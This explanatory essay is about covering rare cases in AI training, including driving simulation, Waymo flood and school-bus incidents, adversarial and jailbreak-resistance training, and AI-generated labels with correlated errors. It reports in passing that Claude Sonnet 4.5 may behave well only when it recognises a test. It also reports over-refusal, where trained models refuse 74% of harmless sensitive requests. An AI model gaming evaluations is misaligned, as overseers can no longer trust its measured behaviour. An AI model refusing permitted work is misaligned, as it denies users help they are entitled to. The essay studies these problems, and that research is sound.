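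Telling agents that they may stop also helps. Plaut and colleagues tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with software tools, and an AI judge scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Instructions to quit when the agent couldn't rule out harm or lacked information raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The experiment didn't compare these instructions with a general reminder to be safe, so the option to quit may not account for all of the improvement.

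Quitting doesn't produce a label unless a person then decides what the agent should have done. Requests triggered by low confidence have the same weakness as uncertainty sampling. The model that gave polite threats a 2% chance of harm would not trigger requests for them, so the developer still has to send people some randomly chosen comments to label.

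## How can training cover situations that rarely occur?

Developers can make examples of a rare situation instead of waiting for it to occur. The main ways are to alter existing examples, simulate new ones, search for inputs that the model gets wrong, and write scenarios from a list of factors. These methods avoid the work of finding rare cases, but someone or something still has to supply the right response to each new case.

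### Altering existing examples

Data augmentation changes an example in a way that should leave its label true. For instance, a developer can mirror, darken or crop a photograph of a dog and keep the label "dog" for each copy. If $t$ is the change and $y(x)$ is the correct label for example $x$, the method assumes that

$$y(t(x)) = y(x).$$

Whether the original label is still correct after an image is altered depends on the task. Mirroring a photo of a dog doesn't change its label, but mirroring an arrow that points left makes it point right. If a daytime driving scene is darkened, an ambulance in it can still be labeled as an ambulance, but the speed that a human driver chose at noon may be too fast at night.

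Developers can vary the names, spelling, formatting or surrounding material in training text. For example, Kutasov and colleagues added unused tools and longer system prompts to Claude's chat training.

Translation is the cheapest way to produce more labelled examples from existing ones. Translating 1,000 labelled English requests into fifty languages avoids the $65,000 cost of labelling each version separately. But a harmless word in one language may be an insult in another, and a veiled threat may no longer be threatening when translated clumsily. The tests in isiXhosa and isiZulu also suggest that machine-translated examples can differ from real requests in important ways.

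Augmentation also only varies what the data already contain. A million altered photographs of vans include no ambulances.

### Simulating rare events on the road

Simulation can supply rare situations that are missing from training data, such as an encounter with an ambulance, and self-driving cars are the main example. Waymo (2026) reported that its software had driven nearly 200 million miles on real roads without a driver and billions of miles in simulation. Its newest simulator is a world model, which generates what the car's cameras and laser sensors would record in a scene. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge, varied collection of videos, so the simulator can produce scenes that Waymo's fleet has never recorded. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a truck facing the wrong way, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Engineers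 can change the car's actions in a recorded drive, change the road layout and the placement of other road users, or generate a scene from a written description.

An older approach, domain randomisation, aims for variety more than realism. The developer varies colours, textures, lighting and the positions of objects so widely that the real world looks to the model like one more variation. Sadeghi and Levine used it in 2016 to teach a small drone to avoid indoor obstacles from simulated images alone. Both approaches assume that the simulator correctly reproduces whatever determines the right action. Randomisation also assumes that real conditions fall within the simulated range.

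In *SimScale*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much simulated driving can help. They reconstructed 3D scenes from 100,000 recorded real scenarios, then moved the car up to 20 metres along the road and 2 metres sideways from its recorded path. Simulated traffic reacted to the car, and a program found a good way to continue. Like DAgger, this supplies examples of recovering from awkward positions, but it does so without letting a half-trained model drive a real car.

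Tian and colleagues raised the scores of several driving models by training them on a mix of real and simulated scenes. The gains were up to 8.6 points on a benchmark of difficult situations and 2.9 points on a broader one. Scores kept rising as they added simulated scenes, up to 237,000, without any new real data.

The 2.9-point gain is probably a better guide to performance on real roads. The difficult benchmark combines 244 real scenarios with 4,164 synthetic ones, rendered with the same technique that Tian and colleagues used for their training scenes. They also kept only the computed routes that did well on parts of the benchmarks' own scoring formula. Because the method rearranges recorded drives, it covers unusual positions better than unusual objects.

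*M4World* (2026) addresses rare objects. Each one often appears in fewer than five clips in its data, so the researchers fine-tune a video generator separately for each object, using half rare clips and half ordinary ones. The developer can then place the object in new scenes, with different weather and lighting. In one case study, generated clips of a truck hauling trees helped a detector recognise such trucks.

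### How developers check realism

The usual measure of realism, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the features of real and generated images. With a single feature it is

$$(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's average and standard deviation in the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) images. *M4World*'s generator scored 34.8 and an earlier one 41.7, where lower is better.

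FID is computed over the whole collection of images, so it reveals little about rare objects. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 across the real images, and one generated image in 1,000 shows an ambulance so badly that the feature is off by 5. This raises FID by only about 0.0002. Shifting the feature by 0.1 in every image, which might be invisible, raises FID by 0.01, over 50 times as much.

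*M4World* therefore adds a check on individual objects, using a vision-language model, which processes images and text, to answer questions such as whether an object is a truck. Generated objects belonged to the right category 91% of the time, compared with 95% for objects in real video. They matched a reference picture 63% of the time, compared with 87% for real video and 13% for the earlier generator. However, the vision-language model detected the requested weather only 77% of the time even in real video, so either its answers or the weather labels must often be wrong.

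A simulation can look realistic but have the wrong physics. For example, flood water may look real at any depth, but the depth determines whether a car can get through. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, concludes that better-looking simulation is unlikely to produce reliable real driving without better testing and systems.

A lower crash rate in simulation can be misleading too. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) reports that one driving algorithm's collision rate fell from around 0.9 to between 0.31 and 0.48 when its training switched from perfect overhead maps to degraded ones. It attributes most of the drop to shorter, more cautious drives. The original drives covered 300 to 500 metres, and 0.9 collisions in 400 metres would be the same rate per metre as 0.4 in about 180 metres.

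### Floods on real roads

On 20 April 2026, two months after Waymo published its simulated flood, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reported that the storm swept the car away.

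Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and at first used weather controls and map changes to keep them off roads likely to flood. It later updated the software to detect flood water better and adjust the route, and resumed service in San Antonio in September. On 18 November it paused service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

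Waymo has not said whether it trained its cars on simulated floods, so these incidents don't prove that such training failed. But the April car did detect the water, so more pictures of floods might not have helped unless the training also taught it when to stop. A cul-de-sac with floating furniture is an easy example of when to stop. Harder and more useful examples would be roads where a few centimetres of water determine whether the car should drive on or turn back.

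### Searching for errors and training on them

Adversarial training adds inputs that somebody found by looking for the model's mistakes. Its best-known form uses changes too small for a person to notice. For each training example, the developer solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part searches for the change $\delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that gives the model $f_\theta$ the largest error $\ell$. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that error while keeping the original label $y$.

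Tiny changes can have large effects because they add up. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image consists of about 150,000 numbers. Suppose a simple model multiplies each number by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Changing every number by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the total by about 0.04, while changes of the same size in the worst direction move it by 15.

Adversarial training, which searches for small changes to an input that cause the model to make errors, needs more computation but no new labels. If each step of the search takes as much computation as an ordinary training step, a ten-step search makes training take about 11 times as much. The method assumes that a small change never alters the right answer, which is usually true. It also assumes that the inputs that cause errors in deployment differ only slightly from the training examples. This is often false, because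 a rare input such as an ambulance differs from a common one such as a van by more than an imperceptible change.

Unrestricted adversarial examples can be any input with a clear right answer, such as a polite threat or a jailbreak. They are closer to real blind spots, but each one needs a new judgement. Lippmann and colleagues retrained their classifiers on such examples.

Retraining a model on generated scenarios relies on it learning a general lesson from specific failures. *SPHINX* (2026), a paper on testing driving models, warns that this may improve performance on those scenarios without correcting the weakness that caused the failures. For example, a car that fails to allow for a cyclist hidden behind a parked van might learn to slow down near vans but not near hedges, which can also hide cyclists.

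Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Beyond Routine Compliance*. They trained three open models with an existing safety method, using data that included 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. The average share of WildJailbreak test attacks that succeeded fell from 81% to 14%. On SafeDialBench, which spreads its attacks over several turns of conversation, the share fell from 61% to 24%. Similarity to the training prompts may explain only part of why the drop was larger on WildJailbreak, because the training data also included other prompts and conversations may be harder to defend. When Feng and colleagues trained guard models on more varied kinds of failure, the models also improved unevenly on kinds they had not seen.

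### Writing scenarios from a grid

A search for failures finds the ones that are easiest to reach, but a developer can spread examples more evenly by listing the factors that make up a situation and combining their values. For example, Waymo has demonstrated its simulator with six times of day and five kinds of weather, which make 30 combinations.

Four factors with ten values each make 10,000 combinations. At $270 per scenario, writing one for each combination would cost $2.7 million. But 100 well-chosen scenarios, costing $27,000, can include every pair of values from any two factors. No smaller set could do this, because any two factors have 100 pairs of values.

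The same trick works with three values per factor, where nine scenarios out of 81 contain every pair:

| Weather | Time | Vehicle | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | Dawn | Van | Street |
| Sunny | Noon | Ambulance | Freeway |
| Sunny | Night | School bus | Junction |
| Rainy | Dawn | Ambulance | Junction |
| Rainy | Noon | School bus | Street |
| Rainy | Night | Van | Freeway |
| Snowy | Dawn | School bus | Freeway |
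| Snowy | Noon | Van | Junction |
| Snowy | Night | Ambulance | Street |

Building the table starts with numbering the values of each factor 0, 1 and 2. If the weather is $a$ and the time is $b$, the vehicle is $a+b$ and the road is $a+2b$, with 3 subtracted until the result is at most 2. This recipe doesn't work for ten values. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that the corresponding arrangement was impossible, and mathematicians didn't find one until 1959.

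The table includes rain at night, an ambulance in the rain and an ambulance at night, but no ambulance on a rainy night. If a car fails only when all three occur together, these nine scenarios will miss the failure.

With ten values per factor, any three factors have 1,000 combinations, and the 100 scenarios contain 100 of them. A particular three-factor failure has about a 10% chance of being included. Choosing 100 scenarios at random gives almost the same chance, 9.5%, but would include only about 63% of the pairs. Covering every combination of three values takes 1,000 scenarios and costs $270,000. To build these scenarios, the developer can combine the first three factors in every possible way and choose the fourth so that the four numbers add up to a multiple of ten.

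A failure of this kind occurred in 2025, when Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars had a feature to stop them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. An August software release changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars then stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, but drove on when their software determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The failure occurred only when a car with the new software met a stopped school bus and the software determined that the car was in the way. A test of the new software with a stopped bus could therefore pass if the software never made that determination.

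NHTSA noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but that experience gave little protection because it came before the new release.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo finished distributing a fix in November 2025. Regulators opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles a year later. The violations may have different causes. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a January incident in which a car stopped and sent a remote assistant a query about whether a school bus with active signals was present. The assistant wrongly answered "No". Waymo also worked with the Austin school district to collect real data on different light patterns, according to a company statement quoted in Koopman's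 *The Waymo School Bus Problem*.

A grid works best when one or two factors cause most failures, and the results in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* give some reason to expect that. But a grid can't reveal a failure that depends on a factor nobody listed. Also, a single scenario for each pair may be enough to expose an error but not enough to teach the right response.

### Training on trick questions

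Wang and colleagues also tested whether data that wasn't about safety could prepare a model for unfamiliar attacks. Their "cunning data", published in September 2026, consists of 72,000 trick questions from Ruozhiba, a Chinese internet forum known for absurd logic. One asks whether someone could avoid failing an exam by not taking it. The researchers hoped that learning to question misleading premises would also help a model notice harmful requests disguised as harmless ones.

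They trained each model using two copies of itself. One copy saw a hint explaining the trick, while the other answered without it. Training moved the second copy's word choices towards those of the first. Some models next trained on about 5,000 safety examples, none of them jailbreaks. Half were harmful requests and half were harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

The table shows averages for the three open models, which had between 4 and 8 billion parameters. A guard model rated the answers, and the attack columns count those rated unsafe or controversial.

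| Training | Strata-Sword attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | SafeDialBench attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 44% | 81% | 61% | 4.3% |
| Trick questions | 40% | 61% | 57% | 2.8% |
| Safety examples | 30% | 74% | 56% | 6.9% |
| Trick questions, then safety examples | 20% | 56% | 49% | 8.5% |

On WildJailbreak, trick questions alone helped more than safety examples alone. Using both gave the best result on all three tests, although over half of the WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded. Trick questions alone lowered scores on a programming test, by 5 and 7 points for two of the models.

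Wang and colleagues did not include a comparison model trained in the same way on 72,000 ordinary questions, so the benefit could come from the training method or the extra practice instead of the tricks. They also ran each setup only once per model. Under 1% of the training questions (681) were related to safety, but they didn't repeat the training without those questions.

Training on trick questions first helped much less when the later safety training was stronger. With the method that had cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks to 14%, starting from a model trained on trick questions lowered the average attack success rate across all three tests from 17.4% to 15.1%. Results got worse in two of the nine combinations of model and test.

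The models' written reasoning shows that adding trick questions before safety training barely changed how often they correctly identified a disguised request (−1.9 to +1.1 points). But the share of cases in which a safety rule took effect before the model began planning a harmful answer rose by 14 to 16 points. This suggests a different explanation from the one Wang and colleagues began with, because the models had apparently already recognised many of the requests. Models similarly recognise some harmful requests in low-resource languages but fail to refuse them.

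### Which dimensions matter?

Wang and colleagues also offer a theory of when such training should carry over to a new disguise. In simplified form, the disguise shifts the model's internal representation of a request by at most

$$\rho\,(a\cos\alpha + L\sin\alpha),$$

where $\rho$ is the size of the change in the request's surface features, such as wording and framing. The angle $\alpha$ measures how far that change points away from the kinds of variation in the training data. The model's sensitivity is $a$ to familiar variation, which training can reduce, and $L$ to unfamiliar variation, which it may not.

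If $\rho = 1$, $a = 0.1$ and $L = 1$, the limit is 0.1 for a completely familiar kind of disguise and 0.59 at an angle of 30 degrees. Wang and colleagues didn't measure these quantities in their models, so the formula explains how training might transfer but doesn't predict whether it will.

In January 2026, alignment researchers debated a broader version of this idea. Its supporters want developers to widen alignment training along both relevant and irrelevant dimensions. Relevant dimensions, such as whether an action would evade human control or give the model more power, change what the model should do. Varying them shows the model where the right answer changes. Irrelevant dimensions, such as names, document formats and conversation length, should make no difference, and varying them teaches the model to ignore them.

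One example is an agent that finds a colleague's medical letter while filing expenses. The developer could vary the company, software and date without changing the right response. Other versions might call for different responses, such as when someone has attached the letter to an expense claim on purpose or there is evidence that someone is in danger. Supporters argue that even a small share of such examples would be better than training a model on minor office tasks and hoping it applies the same principles to decisions about its own shutdown or goals.

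The main objection is that nobody knows how to list the dimensions. Photographs vary along obvious scales, such as size and brightness, but there is no obvious scale for how conversations differ. A model may also divide situations differently from its developers. For example, training for honesty might strengthen honesty only where someone could discover a lie. If every lie in the training examples is discoverable, the examples fit both this narrower rule and the rule of always being honest.

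Varying training examples along more dimensions spreads the data thinly. Twenty yes-or-no features make over a million combinations, so 10,000 examples cover less than 1% of them. A model doesn't need to see every combination if it learns the right general rule, as people often do. But developers can't confirm that it has learned the rule without testing it on dimensions they left out of training, and they may not know what those are.

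Putting a dimension in the wrong group could be worse than leaving it out. If developers treat a user's age as irrelevant and train the model to answer everyone alike, they may create a blind spot for children. The opposite mistake can make a model respond to details that shouldn't matter. If the invented situations look artificial, the model may learn to behave well only when it recognises a test, as may have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

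## Can AI supply the missing labels?

A language model can compare two answers for about one cent, while a person costs about $1.30. A 95% chance of including a one-in-100,000 event requires 300,000 random labels, which would cost $3,000 from the model and $390,000 from people. But the cheaper labels only improve coverage if the model judges unfamiliar cases correctly.

### From labelling rules to written principles

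Before language models could label data, developers were already turning a few human judgements into many labels. In weak supervision, an expert writes labelling rules instead of labelling examples. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) described a system that runs many such rules over unlabelled data. One rule might mark any comment with a slur as harmful, and another might mark any comment from an account with earlier bans. The rules are crude and often contradict each other, so the system estimates how accurate each one is, without any correct answers to check against, and combines their votes.

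That is possible because the rules' agreement with each other contains information about their accuracy. Here is a simplified version of the idea. Suppose rule $i$ is right with probability $a_i$, which is above one half, and the rules make their mistakes independently. Let $m_{ij}$ be how often rules $i$ and $j$ agree minus how often they disagree. Then $m_{ij} = (2a_i-1)(2a_j-1)$, and with three rules

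$$(2a_1-1)^2 = \frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}.$$

If rules 1 and 2 agree on 74% of comments, rules 1 and 3 on 66%, and rules 2 and 3 on 62%, the formula gives $0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, so rule 1 is right 90% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the rules being independent. Suppose all three rules are right 80% of the time, but rule 2 is a copy of rule 1. The formula then estimates that the two copies are 100% accurate and the third rule is 68% accurate, so it treats the copies' shared mistakes as correct and underrates the only independent check.

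In Ratner and colleagues' user study, experts built models 2.8 times faster with Snorkel than by hand, and the models scored 45.5% higher on average than those from seven hours of hand labelling. But Snorkel relies on rules that experts write, and they write them only for cases they think of. A rule that looks for slurs, for example, misses a threat like "I know which school your daughter goes to".

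Anthropic's method of using written principles is more general. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes training a harmless assistant without any human labels for harmful answers. People wrote only a short list of principles, and a model applied them in four steps:

1. The model answers a request, criticises its own answer and rewrites it.
2. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers.
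3. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers, and a model chooses the better one in each pair.
4. A preference model learns from those choices and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic calls the last two steps reinforcement learning from AI feedback. One of its motives was to avoid collecting new human labels whenever the objective changed. A developer who wants an assistant to treat medical letters differently can edit a written principle and run the process again, instead of buying new human comparisons. A principle can also apply to situations its author never considered, which a rule about slurs can't do.

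AI feedback is now routine. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports that language models grade benchmarks, filter pretraining text, supply rewards and monitor deployed systems. Models also write much of the material that other models judge, as with the advice conversations for Claude.

### Equal budgets for people and models

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) asked which source of preference data gives better results for the same money. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks, giving helpful answers and summarising Reddit posts.

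For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model played a randomly chosen persona, wrote a conversation or post, and produced two candidate answers. A 32-billion-parameter model then compared the answers 32 times, in random order, and the majority decided which was better. Each pair cost about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries. Judging was still the main expense, at $1,053 for the helpfulness conversations compared with $16 for writing them.

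The human data came from existing public collections. Banerjee and colleagues priced it at $1.30 per pair, based on what an earlier project paid its workers, and found that prices between $1.00 and $1.60 led to the same conclusions. They measured quality by how often another language model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

With synthetic data, most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars spent. Scores then levelled off or fell. One model's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 88% to 79% at $1,000, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

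Human data barely helped at these budgets, since $1,000 buys only 769 pairs. At $13,000, which buys 10,000 pairs, the best human collection beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but on summaries it didn't catch up for any of them. A little human data even hurt the Qwen model, whose win rate on summaries fell from 41% to 20% after 230 pairs and took about 6,000 pairs to recover.

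Mixing human and synthetic data didn't help either. Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 in several ways, spending 95 to 99% of it on human data. On summaries, every mixture gave the Llama model a win rate between 52 and 56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best synthetic run. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that these mixtures added thousands of them while keeping at least 9,500 human pairs, nearly as many as with human data alone, yet the model got worse. It may have learned conflicting habits from the two sources. Summaries averaged 92 tokens after synthetic training, 213 after human training and only 37 after training on a mixture.

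"Human data" covers very different kinds of data, though. One of the helpfulness collections contains preferences inferred from votes on Reddit, where a joke may get more votes than a useful answer. Training on this collection left all three models worse than no training at all.

The scoring may also favour synthetic data, because one language model chose the training labels and another judged the results. Banerjee and colleagues checked the judge against two team members on 50 comparisons per task. The judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other, but on summaries the two people agreed only 60% of the time.

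### Labelling German TikTok comments

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI labels for hate speech. They collected 277,902 comments from the TikTok accounts of six German parties and used a language model to find the 25,974 that discussed immigration. The task was to separate hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy.

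Six paid workers labelled 5,000 of the comments. Of these, 3,800 were used for training and 1,200, each labelled by at least three people, were kept for evaluation. GPT-5.2 labelled the whole collection for $28, and an open model, Qwen3.5, labelled it on the researchers' own hardware. Hakimi and colleagues then trained four small classifiers on each set of labels. The table gives macro-F1, which averages the scores for hostile and other comments, so a classifier can't score well by labelling every comment harmless.

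| Source of labels | Number | Cost | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base | german-bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,800 | $316 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.740 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.718 |
| Qwen3.5 | 24,774 | own hardware | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 | 0.739 |

Three of the four classifiers did better with $28 of labels from GPT-5.2 than with $316 of human labels. Qwen3.5's labels were roughly as good as human ones.

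Hakimi and colleagues attribute this success to the prompt, which contained two questions. The first was whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and the second was whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. With a single overall question, GPT-5.2 labeled 30% of the comments hostile, compared with 22% in both the two-question version and the human evaluation set. It was apparently treating any negative comment that mentioned immigration as hostile. People had trouble with the single question too, and in a pilot they agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance.

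With 3,800 labels, the two-question prompt raised scores by 0.018 to 0.050. With the full set, the difference between the prompts shrank to at most 0.021, so more labels partly made up for the worse prompt.

The averages hide large errors on particular topics. The next table shows how many percentage points more often each model called a comment hostile than people did.

| Topic | GPT-5.2, one question | GPT-5.2, two questions | Qwen3.5, two questions |
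|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare and economic competition | +29 | +1 | +16 |
| Rejection of immigrants | +32 | 0 | +36 |
| Border control | +45 | +49 | +55 |

The better prompt fixed GPT-5.2's labels on the first two topics but not on border control, where both models seem to react to the vocabulary whatever the commenter's opinion. (The figures for rejection rest on only 22 comments.)

### High scores and missing cases

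Hakimi and colleagues report that the border-control error hardly changed the overall results. If a topic makes up 1% of comments and the labelling model is wrong on half of them, accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. A developer who compared overall scores would choose the cheap labels and never notice that the classifier was suppressing ordinary arguments about borders.

Both cost studies have a more basic limit as evidence about blind spots, because they tested models on data that closely resembled the training data. Hakimi and colleagues drew their test comments from the same accounts and period. Banerjee and colleagues tested on two public collections that they had also used to shape their synthetic data, by showing the generator an example from the relevant collection and removing conversations whose length was unusual for that collection. This makes the synthetic data better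 suited to the test, but it also copies the limits of the original. If long conversations are rare in the human collection, the filter removes them from the synthetic one.

The generator kept using a few standard openings whatever persona it received, so Banerjee and colleagues had to filter out repetitive conversations. A million conversations from such a generator may cover fewer kinds of situation than their number suggests.

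In the TikTok study, gaps could also arise before any labelling. The first model discarded about 252,000 comments as unrelated to immigration. To check for mistakes, Hakimi and colleagues gave 500 of these to GPT-5.2, which found none about immigration. Even if GPT-5.2 was right every time, up to about 0.6% of the discarded comments, or roughly 1,500, could plausibly be about immigration. The check also can't reveal coded insults that both models fail to recognise.

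### Models make the same mistakes

A labelling model is least reliable on the kinds of data its own training covered least, and the model that learns from it often has the same gaps. The preference model that misjudged agent scenarios during the work on Claude is one example. Adding a second model from another company doesn't solve this, because different models make many of the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate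 models, even when different companies had built them.

Models will inevitably agree on some wrong answers, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest. But when one model grades another, it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. As a result, Kim, Garg and colleagues found, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves.

The overlap can be even larger in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but voting couldn't identify which one.

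Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 examples that 100 people had each labelled. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth $9/(1+8\times0.391)$, or about 2.2. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6.

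All nine models agreed on 319 examples, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike. More elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped. One of them, which estimates each model's accuracy from how often the models agree, as weak supervision does, scored lower than a simple majority vote on this test.

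Kohli estimates that human panels are about twice as independent as the model panel, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. This comparison somewhat favors people, because the correct answer was defined as the one most of the 100 annotators chose. Many of the examples are also ambiguous, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. But the model panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on examples where at least 80% of people agreed.

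*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Gorbett and colleagues explain why choosing a different family of models may achieve little. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept it with probability

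$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, they would both accept 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 would only reduce this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering one model's error rate to 15% would help about as much.

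Their measurements on 15 open models fit this pattern. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate checker therefore seems more useful than one from another company, although even the best checker may be weak on the unfamiliar cases that matter here.

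### Examples that the pipeline throws away

Automatic pipelines usually check their own output and delete what fails, which can remove the difficult cases before training starts. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) measured how many examples one such pipeline loses. They wanted a model to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. They gave Qwen3-8B about 40,000 manipulative requests with an added instruction to refuse, and the pipeline kept only the answers that a guard model classified as refusals.

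The first attempt produced no acceptable refusal for 8,009 requests (19.9%), which López-Ávila and colleagues call the "drop set". A standard pipeline would leave these requests out without reporting it. Retrying with progressively stronger instructions reduced the drop set to 79 requests (0.2%).

Losing a fifth of the data matters more if the losses are concentrated in hard requests. Suppose 20% of requests are hard, and the model refuses only 20% of those but 95% of the easy ones. A pipeline that keeps only refusals then loses 20% of all requests. The finished dataset looks large and clean, but hard requests, which most need the emphasis, make up 5% of it instead of 20%.

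It is unknown whether this happened in the political data. López-Ávila and colleagues say only that the dropped requests may be the hardest, and they don't claim that recovering them produced a better model. Recovery also had a possible drawback. After training on the recovered data, the model refused 85% of manipulative political requests, up from 9%, but also 74% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 2%. Those figures come from training on refusals alone, and adding examples of helpful answers greatly reduced refusals of harmless requests in related versions.

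Adding pairs of similar requests helped near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. One request in a pair might ask for a factual account of Australia's refugee policy, and the other for an attack on the officials who enforced it. In a test with a version trained on single attempts, adding the harmless halves of such pairs cut wrongful refusals of harmless requests from 33% to 4%, but correct refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 92% to 88%.

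Banerjee and colleagues' filters caused the same kind of loss, removing about half of the generated conversations. In the TikTok study, Qwen3.5 ran out of space for its reasoning on 136 comments, which Hakimi and colleagues then left out of the training data. These comments may well be difficult, since each needed more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning. Developers may also lose difficult examples when they discard agent tasks that a model never solves. They have to remove broken examples, but they can keep a list of the failures and send some of them to people at little cost.

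### Using the savings to audit hard cases

The best reply to these objections is that cheap model labels let people concentrate on the cases models get wrong. At the TikTok study's prices, a developer who spent $28 on model labels instead of $316 on human ones would have $288 left, enough for about 3,460 human labels at 8.3 cents each.

Some evidence suggests that the advantage of human labels over AI labels is larger on harder tasks. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compares labels from experts, students, crowdworkers and the open model Gemma 3 on 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. The easier task was to record what each opinion was about, such as food or service, and whether it was positive. The harder task also required marking the exact phrase the opinion referred to. A Llama model trained on expert labels beat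 one trained on Gemma's labels by 1.5 points on the easier task and 5.2 points on the harder one. The "expert" labels came from one PhD student correcting existing annotations, so they also benefited from earlier human work.

Human involvement didn't guarantee an advantage, since crowdworkers' labels gave the worst results on the harder task. AI labels also aren't always much cheaper. Donhauser and colleagues estimate that labeling an example costs a quarter of a cent with a model run on one's own hardware, but about 36 cents with the most expensive commercial model, close to the price of having three crowdworkers label it.

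It is hard to know which cases to give people. One option is to give them the examples on which models disagree. In Kohli's main test, the nine models disagreed on 681 of 1,000 examples, which included about 250 of the panel's roughly 280 errors. Reviewers would therefore have to read 68% of the data to see 90% of the errors, and they would still miss the 29 errors on which all nine models agreed. Repeated answers from a single model are an even weaker guide. Gemma's five runs agreed with each other more than two experts did on comparable data, but its labels were usually worse than the experts' labels.

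Reviewing low-confidence predictions has a similar weakness, and AI labels may make it worse. In the TikTok study, classifiers trained on human labels made 2 to 14% of their errors with confidence above 90%. The range was 11 to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21 to 39% with Qwen3.5's. The classifiers trained on AI labels were also trained on over six times as many comments, which could account for some of the difference. Either way, a reviewer who checked only uncertain predictions would miss a larger share of these classifiers' errors.

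Checking for contradictions needs no human labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. But the check misses models that confidently accept the wrong claim and reject the right one.

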